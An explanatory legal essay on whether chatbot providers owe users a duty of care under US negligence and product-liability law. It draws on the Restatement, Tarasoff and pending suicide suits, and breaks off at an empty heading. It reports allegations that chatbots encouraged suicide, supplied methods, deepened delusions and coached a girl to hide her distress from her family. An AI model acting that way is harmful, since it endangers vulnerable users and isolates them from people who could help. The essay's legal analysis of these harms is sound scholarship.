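# Does Liability for Chatbot Harms Require a Special Relationship?

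## When does negligence law require a special relationship?

Negligence is the branch of American law that lets people recover money from someone whose carelessness injured them. Anyone whose activities endanger others must take reasonable care, but people generally have no duty to protect a stranger from a danger they did not create. The best-known exception is a special relationship, a tie recognised by law, such as that between a school and its pupils, which gives one side a duty to protect.

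The rule matters for chatbots because users and their families have sued the companies that develop or offer them (providers) over suicides and other harms. A provider can argue that it merely failed to stop someone from hurting himself or somebody else, and that no special relationship obliged it to try. The plaintiffs can reply that they don't need a special relationship, either because the provider created the danger by building and releasing the chatbot or because the chatbot is a defective product. Both sides rely on rules that courts developed long before chatbots, in cases about drivers, landlords, therapists and employers.

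### Duty comes first

A plaintiff who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the plaintiff suffered actual harm. A duty of care is a legal obligation to act with reasonable care toward the plaintiff, and a defendant breaches it by taking less care than that. The causal link must also be close enough for the injury to fall within the scope of liability, a requirement many courts call proximate cause. Juries usually decide breach, cause and harm, while judges decide duty as a question of law. Justice Kruger wrote for the California Supreme Court in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that recovery depends on duty "as a threshold matter".

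This order helps defendants end cases early. In a motion to dismiss (a demurrer in California state courts), a defendant asks the judge to end the case because the complaint, even if all of it is true, states no valid claim. If the judge finds no duty, the plaintiff loses no matter how careless the defendant was or how bad the injury. This usually happens before the plaintiff has seen any of the defendant's internal records.

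### Two starting points

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* gives the clearest statement of when a duty exists, in its volume on physical and emotional harm. The Institute is a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Its summaries of the law are very influential, but they are binding only in states whose courts adopt them.

Under section 7(a), a person ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care "when the actor's conduct creates a risk of physical harm", even without a relationship to the person harmed. Iowa's supreme court adopted this rule in 2009, in a case that Smith (2021) describes in *A Dereliction of Duty?*. A landowner took a trampoline apart and left it in the yard, a storm blew it onto a road about 38 feet away, and a driver who swerved to miss it rolled his car. The court found a duty without requiring any relationship between landowner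 and driver. Section 7(b) lets a court decide that no duty applies, but only in exceptional cases, for a whole class of cases, and based on "an articulated countervailing principle or policy". For example, a court might decide that bars owe a duty of care to people their drunk customers might injure, but that private hosts owe no such duty for their guests, because social norms do not hold hosts responsible in the same way.

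Under Section 37, people who did not create a risk owe no duty of care unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Older cases distinguish misfeasance (creating or increasing a risk) from nonfeasance (failing to protect someone from a risk one did not create). The torts scholar Francis Bohlen wrote in 1908 that no distinction was "more deeply rooted in the common law". The distinction can produce ugly results. Smith mentions teenagers in Florida who stood by and filmed a man as he drowned, and who faced no liability. Kruger conceded that such outcomes may look morally questionable but gave the usual reasons for keeping the rule: people should be free to choose whether to help a stranger, courts would struggle to say how much unselfishness to demand, and it is hard to say who should pay when fifty people might have attempted a rescue.

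A driver who is looking at a phone, fails to brake and hits a child on a crossing owed that child a duty. A passer-by who sees a child drowning in a pond and could safely wade in, but doesn't, owed no duty, although he and the driver both merely omitted something. Abraham and Kendrick (2023) note in *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty* that the failure to brake could be described as inaction, and so as nonfeasance. Courts do not describe it that way because they look at the driver's entire conduct, which includes putting a car in motion on a public road. Calling the passer-by's walking away an act would not create a duty either, because the child was in the water before he arrived and his walking past did not change the danger.

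So whether the defendant created the risk matters a great deal. In the online journal Jotwell, a review of the article stresses that judges decide this themselves, as a matter of law, although they could leave the hard cases to a jury.

### The exceptions

A plaintiff who cannot rely on section 7 of the Restatement must establish that the defendant had an affirmative duty, which is an exceptional duty to protect, warn or rescue. A statute can impose such a duty, but otherwise the main sources are sections 39 to 42.

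Suppose the passer-by had bumped the child into the pond through no fault of his own. He would still have to help, because section 39 requires anyone whose earlier conduct, "even though not tortious", creates a continuing risk of physical harm to take reasonable care to prevent or limit that harm. The same rule covers a driver whose car breaks down without warning on an unlit bend and who could alert the traffic behind. According to a Jotwell review of work by W. Jonathan Cardi, Ashton Jenne and Chance Villarreal, 32 American jurisdictions have adopted the rule, but few cases apply it. This may be partly because a plaintiff who can show that the defendant created the risk can usually rely on section 7 directly.

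If the passer-by were the child's teacher on a school outing, the two would have a special relationship. Section 40 covers relationships with the victim, which Kruger described as those that give the victim "a right to expect" protection. The Restatement lists carriers and passengers, innkeepers and guests, businesses open to the public and their visitors, employers and employees, schools and students, landlords and tenants, and custodians and people in their custody. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not include companies and the people who use their products at home.

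Even a recognised special relationship creates a duty only within limits. *Close Encounters of the Third Kind*, Steenson's survey of how state courts have received the Restatement, describes a 2021 Arizona case in which one student shot another off campus. The school owed the victim no duty because she had left its control and the court saw no sign that the danger to her had arisen before she left. In suicide cases, a claim may fail because there was no special relationship at all. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), which Kruger discusses, parents sued church counsellors who had advised their son before he killed himself. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no special relationship of custody or control with him, and so no duty to prevent his death.

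Section 41 covers relationships with the person who does the harm. If an older boy pushes the child into the pond while his father looks on, the father may be liable for failing to control him. The Restatement also lists custodians, employers when the job helps an employee do the harm, and mental-health professionals. The last category comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at the university's hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman whom the psychologist could readily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, and they did so briefly but let him go when he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

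Tarasoff's parents sued. The therapists had no relationship with Tarasoff, but the court held that their relationship with Poddar was enough to give them a duty to protect her. A therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to others must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the circumstances, that may mean warning the victim or calling the police. The campus police had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with either her or Poddar.

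Under Section 42, someone who undertakes a service that he knows or should know will reduce a risk to another person must use reasonable care if carelessness would increase the risk or if someone relies on him to do it properly. This duty could apply if the passer-by told the other people at the pond that he would get the child, they stayed back, and he then changed his mind. Arizona's supreme court applied the rule to a radiologist whom an employer had paid to read a job applicant's chest X-ray. The applicant was not his patient, but he owed her reasonable care because he had undertaken to read the X-ray.

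### Product liability

Product liability is a separate body of law that requires a defective product but no special relationship. A business that sells or distributes a defective product is liable for the injuries the defect causes. The product may have a manufacturing defect, where one unit departs from its intended design; a design defect, which makes every unit unreasonably dangerous; or missing or inadequate warnings. For manufacturing defects, the seller is liable even if it took every possible care. For design and warnings, many states apply tests that are close to negligence, such as whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The injured person need not have bought or used the product. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court let bystanders sue the maker of a defective car.

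### Where the states part ways

Most states do not follow the Restatement's scheme for duty exactly. Much of the disagreement is over foreseeability. The drafters left it out of the duty analysis and had juries consider it when deciding breach and scope of liability. Smith cites a 2011 count in which 33 of 51 American courts asked, as part of duty, whether the plaintiff was a foreseeable victim. Florida courts ask whether the defendant's conduct created a foreseeable "zone of risk". Steenson lists Delaware, Indiana and Kansas as having rejected the Restatement's approach outright.

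Arizona's rejection of section 7 bears most directly on chatbots, because the court objected to risk creation itself as a basis for duty. Ernest Quiroz died of mesothelioma, a cancer associated with asbestos, which his family said he had breathed in as a boy from the clothes his father wore to work at a Reynolds Metal plant. In *Quiroz v. Alcoa* (2018), Justice Gould wrote for a 5–2 majority that the employer owed the son no duty. In Arizona the plaintiff must always prove a duty, which can come only from a special relationship or from public policy. The court looks for public policy first in statutes and then in settled case law. Gould objected that section 7 would create a duty in virtually every case, because a plaintiff who says that the defendant injured him is in effect saying that the defendant created a risk.

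He is right that the duty is broad. But a broad duty does not by itself create broad liability, because the plaintiff must still prove breach and causation, and section 7(b) lets judges limit the duty. Arizona also recognises duties that do not depend on a relationship. Motorists there owe one another a duty of care even though they are strangers, and Gould derived that duty from the traffic laws. An Arizona plaintiff with no recognised relationship to the defendant therefore needs a comparable source of public policy.

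California had reached the opposite result on workers' clothes in *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), holding that employers who used asbestos owed a duty to members of their workers' households. Kruger set out the state's general method in 2021. Three athletes whose taekwondo coach had sexually abused them as teenagers sued the sport's national governing body and the United States Olympic Committee for failing to protect them. They argued that a court could find a duty without any special relationship by weighing the policy factors in *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), which include foreseeability, moral blame, the burden on the defendant and the availability of insurance. The court rejected that argument, holding that a judge must first find that the defendant created the risk, or that a special relationship or some other recognised ground gives rise to an affirmative duty. The policy factors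 apply only after that finding, and they can only limit a duty. The dismissal of the Olympic Committee stood, while the claim against the governing body went on.

Kruger added in a footnote that the rule against a duty to protect does not apply to a defendant whose own conduct increased the risk. That point decided only part of *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023). Victory, a construction company, allegedly broke a San Francisco health order in 2020 by moving workers who might have been exposed to COVID-19 onto Robert Kuciemba's site. He caught the virus and passed it to his wife Corby, who spent weeks in hospital. Victory argued that it had no special relationship with her, but Justice Corrigan wrote that she did not need one because she was complaining of the company's own misconduct. It did not matter that Victory had not created the virus or that her husband had innocently carried it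 home.

Corby Kuciemba still lost. The court applied the *Rowland* factors and found that the harm was foreseeable and that moral blame favoured a duty, but that the burden of imposing one outweighed both. It reasoned that employers cannot eliminate infection even with perfect precautions, that they have little control over what workers do after hours, and that fear of lawsuits might lead essential businesses to slow down or close. Corrigan acknowledged that the balance might come out differently in future. A California court could therefore reject a chatbot provider's argument that a duty requires a special relationship and still find that the provider owes no duty.

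Minnesota law recognizes a duty based on either a special relationship or risk creation, and requires foreseeable harm for both. Steenson reports a Minnesota case that resembles chatbot cases more closely than those involving asbestos or viruses do, because the defendant sold a product to the public and a customer misused it. A driver got high by inhaling 3M's dust remover and hit a woman on a pavement in Duluth. She conceded that she had no special relationship with 3M. The trial judge dismissed her claim, reasoning that selling a product that others might misuse was nonfeasance. In 2019 the state's court of appeals reversed, because making and selling the product could itself have created a foreseeable risk to her. One judge dissented, finding the link between a household cleaning product and a car on the pavement too remote to support a duty.

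## Does releasing a chatbot count as creating a risk?

A plaintiff who wants a court to treat a chatbot provider as Minnesota's court of appeals treated 3M has to establish four premises:

1. Releasing and running a chatbot is affirmative conduct.
2. That conduct raises the risk of physical harm above what it would be without the chatbot.
3. A failure to intervene, such as not ending a conversation about suicide, is part of that conduct, just as failing to brake is part of driving.
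4. No policy reason exempts chatbot providers from the usual duty.

If all four hold, the provider owes ordinary reasonable care under section 7 of the Restatement, the no-duty rule in section 37 does not apply, and the plaintiff does not have to show a special relationship.

Both sections depend on the phrase "creates a risk". The torts scholar Jane Stapleton complained in *The Risk Architecture of the Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2009) that the drafters had never defined it. She also showed that creating a risk can't simply mean being a factual cause of harm. A passer-by who leaves a stranger's child to drown is a factual cause of the death, since the child would have lived if he had acted, yet he owes no duty. A 2004 draft had said that anyone whose conduct is a factual cause of harm has necessarily created a risk, but the drafters dropped that sentence after criticism.

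Stapleton then went through the drafters' examples to work out what they meant. She concluded that a person creates a risk by an affirmative act that exposes other people to more physical risk than they would have faced without it. The danger may come from somebody else, as when a bar serves a drunk customer or a landlord lets a house to the owner of a vicious dog.

Her article dealt with a 2005 draft. The published section 7(a), reprinted in the defence lawyers' guide *New Duty and Causation Analysis*, has the same wording and also doesn't define creating a risk. A comment to the section gives a definition close to Stapleton's, under which conduct creates a risk if it leaves another person in greater danger than he would have faced without it. This definition leaves open how a court should make the comparison.

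### Acting or merely giving access

The drafters' examples of risk-creating acts include driving a car, hiring employees and supplying a product, so releasing a chatbot seems clearly to count. An act can create a risk even if the harm comes much later, as when someone gives a neighbour a contaminated tin of food that the neighbour opens long afterwards. On Stapleton's reading, it also doesn't matter whether anyone could have known of the danger. Two people who touched hands in 1609 might have created a risk of infection that nobody at the time understood.

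A provider might answer that it only gives people access to a tool. Stapleton thought that merely permitting access was a doubtful case, and gave the example of a shopkeeper who locks his gun in a box and leaves it there for years. Only putting the gun there was an act, yet she had no doubt that a court would hold him to a duty for the whole period. She could not find a coherent place for that duty in the Restatement, and suggested treating control over a dangerous object as a special relationship in its own right. A plaintiff who accepts the provider's description may therefore still need a special relationship, though of an unusual kind.

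The description does not fit most chatbots well. A provider that runs a chatbot on its own servers computes every reply, so its conduct continues for as long as the user keeps typing. The shopkeeper is a better match for a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download and run. The developer acts when it publishes the model but takes no part in what happens on the user's computer afterwards. If it took reasonable care at the time and discovers a danger a year later, section 7 may no longer require it to warn users. Stapleton makes this point about the tin of food: on one reading, a friend who learns only later that it was bad has already satisfied the section 7 duty, and any duty to warn must come from another section.

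### Riskier than what?

The drafters used the example of a shop that stays open in a dangerous and isolated neighbourhood to explain the baseline. To decide whether the shop creates a risk of crime to its customers, a court must consider what would have happened if the shop had not been operating. A customer might have run the same risk somewhere else or given up late-night shopping.

So the comparison is with no shop at all, not with the same shop plus better lighting and a guard. Whether the owner should have hired a guard is a question of breach. Stapleton gives a good reason for separating duty from breach: if only unreasonable conduct gave rise to a duty, nobody could satisfy the duty by being careful.

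In a chatbot case, then, a plaintiff cannot establish risk creation just by pointing to a missing safeguard. Suppose a chatbot never displayed a crisis line number. A safer chatbot would have displayed it, but the user would not have seen it without a chatbot either. The plaintiff needs to allege that the chatbot made matters worse, for example by describing a suicide method, discouraging the user from talking to his parents, or keeping him up night after night.

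Under the shop comment, a provider could also argue that it added nothing to the danger if the user would otherwise have opened a rival chatbot that was just as bad. Taken literally, this argument would let every company in a market full of dangerous chatbots escape liability by pointing to the others. Courts don't excuse a careless driver because another might have come along, and it is hard to see why they should do so here. But the comment's reference to "an equivalent risk of attack at some other location" does support the provider, and Stapleton herself doubted that courts could answer such questions with confidence.

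The shop's case doesn't depend on the baseline, because the owner's special relationship with his customers creates a duty whether or not the shop raised the crime rate. A person using a chatbot at home has no listed relationship to rely on, so the baseline may decide his case.

### A chatbot that prevents more suicides than it contributes to

The baseline is hardest to apply to a chatbot that does both good and harm. In an example with invented numbers, 10 million people use a chatbot for a year, and 1,000 of them would have killed themselves without it. The chatbot persuades 100 of those 1,000 to get help. It also contributes to the deaths of 20 people who would otherwise have lived, 18 of them among the million heaviest users.

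| Users | Suicides without the chatbot | Prevented | Added | Suicides with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million heavy users | 300 | 10 | 18 | 308 |
| 9 million other users | 700 | 90 | 2 | 612 |
| All 10 million | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 920 |

If a court counts total risk, the chatbot reduces it, so the second premise is false. The provider then owes no section 7 duty to any of the 20, even if it could have saved all of them with a change that cost nothing. This seems wrong, because an ambulance service's drivers still have to look out for pedestrians even though the service saves far more people than they hit.

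Counting by user gives an answer that depends on how much the court knows about the user. The risk falls from 10 to 9.2 in 100,000 for a user picked at random, but rises from 30 to 30.8 in 100,000 for a heavy user. The provider would owe a duty to heavy users but not to anyone else, including the two lighter users whose deaths it contributed to. A plaintiff would also have a reason to keep narrowing the group of users considered until its risk had gone up, and a provider would have a reason to keep widening it.

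Esper and Keating (2006) argue in *Abusing "Duty"* that duty rulings must be categorical, setting the standard for a whole class of defendants, such as ski-lift operators or sellers of prescription drugs. They accuse California's courts of fitting duty to the outcome wanted in a particular case. A duty that began after a certain number of hours of use would be open to the same criticism.

Counting by conversation makes the second premise much easier to satisfy. The court looks at the exchanges before a death and asks whether the user would have been safer without them. One worry is that the court picks out those exchanges only because somebody died, which is close to the 2004 draft's mistake of treating every cause as a created risk. The plaintiff must still show that the replies raised the risk rather than merely failing to lower it.

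Suppose a chatbot talks a man out of suicide in March and gives him a method in June. It has probably extended his life over the year, but it put him in danger in June. A surgeon who saved a patient in March would still owe him reasonable care in June, and could not excuse a careless second operation by pointing to the first.

Stapleton left open, in a footnote, whether a reduction in one peril should offset an increase in another. Her definition refers to "total physical risks", which helps the provider. But the drafters' own examples of risk creation include a doctor prescribing medication, and most prescriptions presumably leave patients safer overall. She also reads the Restatement as describing conduct quite specifically, as driving on Main Street at noon on a given day at forty miles per hour rather than driving in general. The nearest equivalent here is what the provider did with this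 user in the period before the harm. On that reading, the provider owed all 20 a duty. The 100 lives saved would still matter when the jury decides whether the provider was careless, because a precaution has a serious drawback if it makes the chatbot less helpful to other people. A judge could also consider the lives saved as a policy reason for limiting the duty.

### Failing to step in

The complaints against a provider may concern things it did not do, such as ending a conversation or alerting a parent. The third premise relies on the entire-conduct rule to cover these complaints. Under that rule, a court asks "whether the actor's entire conduct created a risk of physical harm", in the words of the 2005 draft, rather than whether the particular lapse was an act or an omission.

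Judges have disagreed about this. In the Wisconsin case *Behrendt v. Gulf Underwriters Insurance*, Justice Roggensack argued that if the alleged negligence is an omission, the court must ask whether the defendant had an affirmative duty to do what he omitted. Another justice replied that she had misread the Restatement, and that a person whose whole course of conduct has created a risk must use reasonable care "by act or omission alike". The second justice's reading fits the drafters' text better. Under Roggensack's approach, a driver who failed to brake would owe a duty only if the plaintiff first established an affirmative duty to brake.

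The rule covers only the risks that the conduct created. Driving creates a risk of collisions, but a driver who sees a stranger drowning in a pond has no duty to stop, because his driving did not put the stranger in the water. Suppose a student using a chatbot for algebra mentions that he plans to kill himself that night, and the chatbot goes on explaining quadratic equations. The response is appalling, but he is in no more danger than he would have been with a textbook. Without some sign that the chatbot had made things worse, its failure to respond looks like a failure to rescue, and the plaintiff would need to establish an affirmative duty. If the chatbot had spent weeks encouraging his despair, its failure to stop would be part of the conduct that endangered him.

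### What would be left of the no-duty rule?

In *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky (2009) object that the Restatement defines risk creation so broadly that it leaves very little for the no-duty rule to cover. Their examples include a man who co-signs a car loan for a friend he knows is prone to road rage, a woman who meets a date at a bar where her violent ex-boyfriend sometimes drinks, and a website that carries an advertisement for massages, which a customer answers in order to rob the masseuse. Each has raised the chance that somebody will get hurt, and each could face a lawsuit under the Restatement.

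Courts have generally refused to go that far. Goldberg and Zipursky cite decisions in favour of banks that financed bad drivers' cars, phone companies sued after distracted drivers crashed, and gun makers sued by shooting victims. They anticipated that a defender of the Restatement could say these defendants would have won anyway because they had not been careless. But the judges in the phone cases relied on duty and proximate cause, not on breach, which is normally for the jury to decide. A jury might well find a phone maker careless for not including a hands-free kit with every phone.

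The objection is persuasive as an account of what courts have done. It does not prove that the no-duty rule would disappear, since a passer-by who leaves a child to drown still owes nothing. It is also weaker against chatbots than against lenders. Most of the decisions involve a second wrongdoer who injured the victim, whereas in a suicide case the person who died was the user. A provider's system also takes part in the conversation, while a bank has no part in how its customer drives. Goldberg and Zipursky suggest in a footnote that the core of misfeasance is "doing unto another" rather than creating a risk, and a chatbot that urges a user to kill himself seems to meet even that narrower test. Their objection has more force if the user attacks somebody else.

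### Neutral tools

Providers can also cite *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, a 2019 decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Wesley Greer posted in a heroin group on Experience Project, an anonymous social network, asking where he could find heroin in Jacksonville. The site used algorithms to recommend groups to its users, and it emailed Greer when a dealer posted in the same group. Greer bought heroin containing fentanyl from the dealer in August 2015 and died the next day.

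The court dismissed his mother's case mainly under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. But it also held that the company owed Greer no duty under California law. The company's recommendations and notifications worked the same way for every group, so the court thought they had not made him worse off. Eric Goldman, in *A Significant Section 230 Defense Win in the Ninth Circuit*, reads this as an emphatic rejection of any general duty of care for services that host users' posts.

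The usual reply is that a chatbot generates its own output, including any answer that tells a user how to die. Greer and the dealer, by contrast, wrote the messages that brought them together, and the site passed those messages on.

A provider might argue that its system is neutral too, because the same software answers questions about algebra and about suicide. *Dyroff* does not rule out this argument. A case note in the Golden Gate University Law Review, *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group, Inc*, defends the result but criticises the court for not defining "content-neutral". Still, a product can work the same way for every customer and endanger some people, as 3M's dust remover did.

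Salib (2024) complicates the reply in another way. He argues that nobody communicates through a chatbot's output, because the company builds the system to produce almost anything and has not conceived or endorsed what it produces. If he is right, the company has not said what its chatbot writes. That doesn't weaken the case for a duty, because a company can create a risk without communicating anything. He concludes that the output is not protected speech, which helps plaintiffs with the next objection.

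### Speech between strangers

Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, thinks the relationship matters even if the provider has acted. Her 2023 essay on negligent AI speech starts from how courts treat careless words. According to *Negligent AI Speech*, a summary by the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, she expects duty to depend mainly on how courts see the relationship between a chatbot and its user. If the two are like strangers, courts will probably treat the output like a book or a social media post, whose readers can rarely sue for negligence when they rely on bad information. If the chatbot is more like a doctor or a financial adviser, the provider may owe the user the duty a professional owes a client. She recommends that courts begin by treating AI output like Google search results or mass media.

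In Bambauer's main precedent, a publisher was not liable to readers who ate poisonous mushrooms that its book had identified as edible. Margot Kaminski explains in her Jotwell review that Bambauer would extend that result to chatbots whose errors resemble a book's. Bambauer also considers comparing a chatbot to a precocious child who wanders off, and its developer to a parent who may have supervised the child badly. She presents none of these analogies as a perfect fit. In her introduction, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law* post, she warns that existing duty rules could be too broad, too narrow, or both.

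Her position conflicts directly with the four-premise argument but does not undermine its first three premises. The mushroom book plainly increased its readers' risk of poisoning. If its publisher owed them no duty, the reason must be that courts want to protect the circulation of ideas, which is the kind of policy exemption the fourth premise denies. A judge who accepted that exemption would have to explain why it covers chatbots. The comparison with a book works best for a single wrong answer to a factual question, and less well for a system that adapts to one person over months, which no book can do.

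Bambauer wrote in 2023 that the First Amendment gives no absolute immunity from negligence claims over physical harm. She returned to the subject in 2025 in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, after a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go forward. She insisted that chatbot output is speech, but agreed with the judge that product claims could proceed if they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than the content of the conversations.

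### Products that people misuse

A Georgia case about Snapchat gives some support to plaintiffs who challenge a product's design. In September 2015 Christal McGee drove into the back of Wentworth Maynard's car at 107 miles per hour while using Snapchat's Speed Filter, which recorded her speed on a photo or video she could share. Maynard was severely injured, and he and his wife sued both McGee and Snapchat. The state's court of appeals held that a manufacturer's duty to design safe products does not extend to people injured by someone else's intentional and wrongful misuse of the product.

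The Georgia Supreme Court reversed. Justice Colvin (2022), in *Maynard et al. v. Snapchat, Inc*, wrote that manufacturers must use reasonable care to reduce the foreseeable risks of their designs, and that this duty has no blanket exception for third-party misuse. The Maynards had alleged that Snapchat knew drivers were competing to record speeds of 100 miles per hour, that it designed its products to encourage this, and that it knew of at least one earlier crash. The court held that these allegations were enough to establish a duty at that stage. Two justices dissented. Justice Bethel argued that a manufacturer need only anticipate lawful uses of its product, and McGee had been committing crimes.

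The decision helps with cases where a chatbot user harms someone else, because the design duty covered a stranger in another car. But it does not adopt the Restatement's approach. Colvin repeated that Georgia ordinarily recognises no "general legal duty to all the world", and she made foreseeability part of the duty. She left proximate cause to the lower court. Goldman, in *Snapchat May Have a Duty Not to Design Dangerous Software*, complained that the opinion buried important free speech issues and exposed every internet service to claims when criminals misuse its tools.

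A California appeals court ruled for Apple in 2018 after a driver using FaceTime caused a crash, partly because nothing Apple did had induced him to drive recklessly. In a part of her opinion that did not win a majority, Colvin distinguished that case because the Maynards had alleged encouragement. Plaintiffs who rely on *Maynard* against a chatbot provider will have a stronger case if they too can allege that the design encouraged the dangerous behaviour and that the provider had seen it happen before.

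## How have the parties and the courts described the conduct?

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida accepted something close to the four-premise argument. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer III killed himself in February 2024. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, their former employer, which later rehired them. She alleged that Sewell became addicted to the app within a couple of months and fell in love with a character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In his last messages he asked the character what it would think if he came home right now, and it answered "please do my sweet king".

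The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), written by Judge Anne Conway, first addresses the special relationship. The defendants argued that they had no such relationship with Sewell and therefore owed him no duty. Florida courts do not ordinarily hold anyone liable for another person's suicide, but a defendant can assume a duty by taking custody and control of someone, as a hospital does with a patient it confines. Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of her son, but argued that Character Technologies controlled the app and had aimed it at minors. Conway wrote that Garcia had cited no authority for treating that as enough.

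Conway found a duty anyway, using the rule in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992). There, a man's trenching machine hit a buried power cable, and the Florida Supreme Court held that a duty arises "whenever a human endeavor creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". A later Florida decision adds that the defendant must be in a position to control the risk. Conway held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. Although control over the app did not make the company Sewell's custodian, it helped establish a duty based on risk creation.

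The ruling supports the first two premises, though it does so under Florida law. *McCain* makes foreseeability part of duty, so Conway relied on allegations that the defendants knew of the danger, for example that Google employees had warned before the founders left that users might read too much into a chatbot's words. She did not address three questions that an appeals court would probably have raised: how much danger Sewell would have faced without the app, why *McCain* should prevail over the Florida suicide cases she had just cited, and why Google, which denied making or distributing the app, counted among those who had released it.

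### Design and words

The defendants also argued that the app was a service, so product liability did not apply. Conway accepted that courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, and that they disagree about whether social media sites are products. She drew on a Florida trial court's decision about Lyft's app, which had allegedly distracted a driver who then hit the plaintiff. That court allowed a product liability claim because the alleged defect was in the app, not in any idea it conveyed.

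Conway treated Character A.I. as a product only for Garcia's complaints about its design, which included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters that imitated human habits such as stuttering. What the characters wrote about sex or suicide could not itself be the defect, but it could be how the harm came about, because Conway reasoned that the design defects had made the harmful conversations possible. She also let a claim for failure to warn proceed. Although failing to warn is an omission, this claim, like any product claim, did not require a special relationship.

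Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the line between design and ideas "completely nonsensical", since nobody can describe an app's defects without describing what the app does. He has a point about the stuttering, which is both a design feature and words on a screen. Age checks are easier to separate from ideas, because a court can decide whether the company should have checked a user's age without reading any conversations. Goldman also argued that the First Amendment forbids the government to require age checks. That argument is weaker now than when he made it, because a month after Conway's order the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic sites.

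On free speech, Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the app's output was speech. She borrowed Justice Barrett's question of whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model. Goldman thinks Conway was plainly wrong because words strung together are speech by definition. He thinks the court could sensibly have asked only who was speaking, and Salib's answer to that is nobody.

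Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she did not find that the app had endangered Sewell or that anyone had been careless. No jury will decide those questions in this case, because the parties settled. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a filing of 7 January 2026 showed an agreement covering the company, its founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, the court then dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. Conway's ruling remains a trial judge's reading of Florida law, and other judges may follow or ignore it.

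### Suits over harm to users

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. More suits followed, and in February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve of the California cases. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) groups them under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases".

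These plaintiffs mostly allege acts. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), they say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people who later died information about how to harm themselves. If they can prove this, they don't have to argue that OpenAI should have rescued anyone.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post saying its top priority was to make sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse". Making things worse is roughly what the second premise requires a plaintiff to show, though OpenAI was describing its aims, not admitting a duty. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

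OpenAI doesn't really deny in either defence that it had a duty. The misuse defence is mostly about who caused the death and how to divide the blame, and a company's duty may extend to misuse it could foresee, as the court held in Georgia's Snapchat case. The referrals are evidence that OpenAI took care. They could defeat the duty itself only if a court let helpful replies offset harmful ones, and his parents allege that ChatGPT also gave him information about methods.

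In *Gavalas v. Google*, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who killed himself in October 2025, alleges a more even mixture of acts and omissions. Google's chatbot Gemini allegedly guided Jonathan on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport (O'Brien, 2026). *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (Mekelburg, Metz and Arroyo, 2026) adds that it allegedly told him he could let go of his physical form and join it in the metaverse. When he worried about his family, it allegedly instructed him to leave letters and videos.

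The alleged omission is that Google never restricted Jonathan's account. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, writes that, according to the father's filing, the account drew 38 flags for sensitive content in five weeks. It stayed open even after Jonathan reportedly uploaded photos of knives and a video of himself crying. Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, sees this as a reason to consider giving AI companies a duty to protect. But if Gemini wrote what the father alleges, the father doesn't need a new duty. Under the entire-conduct rule, leaving the account open was part of running a system that was endangering Jonathan at the time. The flags then help prove breach, because they suggest what Google knew or could have found out.

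Google moved to dismiss the case in May 2026. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) describes Google's argument that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability. Even if a judge accepted this argument, the father could still argue that Google was negligent in how it built and ran Gemini, because ordinary negligence does not require a product.

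Another suit against Google, filed in November 2026, avoids one of the difficulties with the baseline. In EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), lawyers for the plaintiff, a 13-year-old girl called Emma, allege that Gemini diagnosed her with severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family. They also allege that nobody alerted her parents or her school. They say that Emma never went looking for a chatbot and that Gemini appeared one day in Google search on her school laptop. If that is right, Google can hardly argue that she would otherwise have used an equally dangerous rival chatbot.

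### Suits over harm to other people

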